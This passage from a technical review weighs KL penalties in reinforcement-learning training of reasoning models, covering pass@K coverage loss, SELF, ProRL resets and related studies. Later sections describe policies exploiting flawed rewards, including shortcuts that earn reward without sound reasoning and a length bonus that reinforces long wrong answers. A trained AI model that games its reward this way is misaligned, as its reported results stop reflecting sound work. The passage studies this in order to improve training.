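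This KL penalty compares the current policy with a filtered copy of itself instead of with the starting model. The filter removes every token with less than 2% of the most likely token's probability and rescales the rest. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.8, "wait" at 0.03 is kept and an irrelevant word at 0.001 is removed. The penalty applies only when an unlikely token that passes the filter appears in a response with a negative advantage, so it helps keep training from eliminating the token because the attempt failed. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above the best earlier method in the comparison. A 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 3,000 steps.

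### Whether training finds new reasoning

The argument over the penalty is part of a larger dispute about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its starting model could not. Yue and colleagues found that trained models do better with one attempt, but their starting models catch up and often solve more problems when both have many attempts. They found the same pattern in visual tests that excluded multiple-choice questions. The exclusion matters because a model guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

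Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, studied how this loss of coverage develops during training. They trained text-only models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. In the run they tracked, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@256 fell below that of the starting model after about 300 steps and continued to decline. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 on the Minerva benchmark rose from 11.60% to 29.40%, while pass@256 fell from 66.91% to 60.66%. On AIME 2024, however, the same model improved even with the largest number of attempts.

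The researchers trace the decline to interference between problems. Updates that improve one solution also change the probabilities of others, and most of the updates often come from problems the model already solves. On Minerva, for example, the starting model was more accurate when it reasoned in code, but on the training problems it did better in ordinary language. Training made the model reason mostly in ordinary language on all problems, and it lost solutions that depended on code. A VLM could similarly learn a habit that works on most of its training charts and lose one that it needs elsewhere.

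Nguyen and colleagues argue that a reverse KL penalty cannot prevent this, because it barely increases when the policy abandons a solution. Their method, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong and uses a forward KL penalty to preserve the starting model's solutions. It raised pass@256 on Minerva to 71.70%, with pass@1 at 30.42%. Because SELF changes both the training problems and the penalty, the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. As the previous section explained, GRPO's usual KL estimate already acts like a forward penalty on each token, but only in responses that the policy still generates. A penalty computed from the starting model's responses can also preserve those that the policy has stopped generating.

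ProRL, a method for text-only models, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It reports that reasoning ability expands with much longer training and periodic resets of the reference model to the current policy. According to Nguyen and colleagues, ProRL attributes earlier losses of coverage to too little reinforcement learning and to over-specialised pre-training. But in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, which did not reset the reference model, longer training made coverage worse.

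The formula for the best policy suggests why resets could matter. In the earlier example, the reference model uses a shortcut 50 times as often as sound reasoning, and sound reasoning receives a reward 0.2 higher. At β = 0.2, perfect optimisation improves the odds of sound reasoning only from 1 to 50 to about 1 to 18. If the trainer resets the reference model after each round, the odds become about 1 to 7 after the second round and 1 to 2.5 after the third, and after the fourth sound reasoning is slightly more common than the shortcut. Four rounds at β = 0.2 reach the same end point as one round at β = 0.05, but each round limits how far the policy can move before the next reset.

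Resets speed up a flawed reward's effect in the same way. If the shortcut earns 0.2 more than sound reasoning, the odds against sound reasoning grow from 50:1 to about 2,700:1 after four rounds. Resets also don't help the policy learn a solution it never samples.

The results from 2026 do not settle the dispute. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, GRPO did not reduce pass@256 with the penalty, and reduced it by less than a point without the penalty. In a second experiment, starting from a model that already wrote long reasoning, GRPO with the penalty lowered pass@64 from 77.8% to 77.1%. These changes are too small to show that training either expands or shrinks coverage. Lin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the pass@32 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 61.61% to 70.04%, and EXPO raised it to 72.20%. But 32 attempts may be too few for the starting model to catch up.

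Pass@K also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. Wen and colleagues' trained model kept its lead on AIME under CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning, so the outcome of the dispute can depend on whether a lucky guess counts as a solution.

### How both positions can be right

The experiments that favour a weaker penalty mostly test what the model was trained to do. In the geometry experiment, the model trained without a penalty scored best on hard geometry problems and worst on general visual questions. Training length also matters, since Hong and colleagues' unpenalised model was ahead for most of the run and then declined. A researcher who stopped early and tested only mathematics would remove the penalty without seeing the later decline or the weaker general ability.

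The studies also differ in the quality of their rewards. Xiao and colleagues and Hong and colleagues relied mainly on matching answers to a key, which leaves few large errors for a policy to exploit. The reward for PAPO's image term was easy to exploit, and a stronger penalty prevented collapse there. But even with a flawless answer key, a weaker penalty may not improve reasoning, because it allows both useful habits and shortcuts that usually give the right answer to spread. GRPO-CARE did find more consistent reasoning after removing the penalty, though consistent reasoning can still be unsound.

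Separating these effects would require training with several values of β under both an accurate and a flawed reward, then checking whether the reasoning is sound. The FAST-GRPO and APO ablations don't do this; they vary the penalty and measure accuracy, response length or stability. Qiu and colleagues score the reasoning, but their main experiments vary the noise and its correction, not β.

FAST-GRPO combines a loose penalty with an imperfect reward on some questions. On questions it classes as complex, a wrong response earns up to half a point for being longer than average. If every response to such a question is wrong and correctly formatted, length alone determines the advantages, so training reinforces the longest wrong responses. The penalty is also at its weakest in this case, with β at its minimum of 0.001. Even so, the model's responses on three mathematics benchmarks shortened from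 an average of 340 tokens before training to 176 after. Responses to hard geometry problems also shortened, from 412 tokens to 304, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure whether the reasoning was any sounder.
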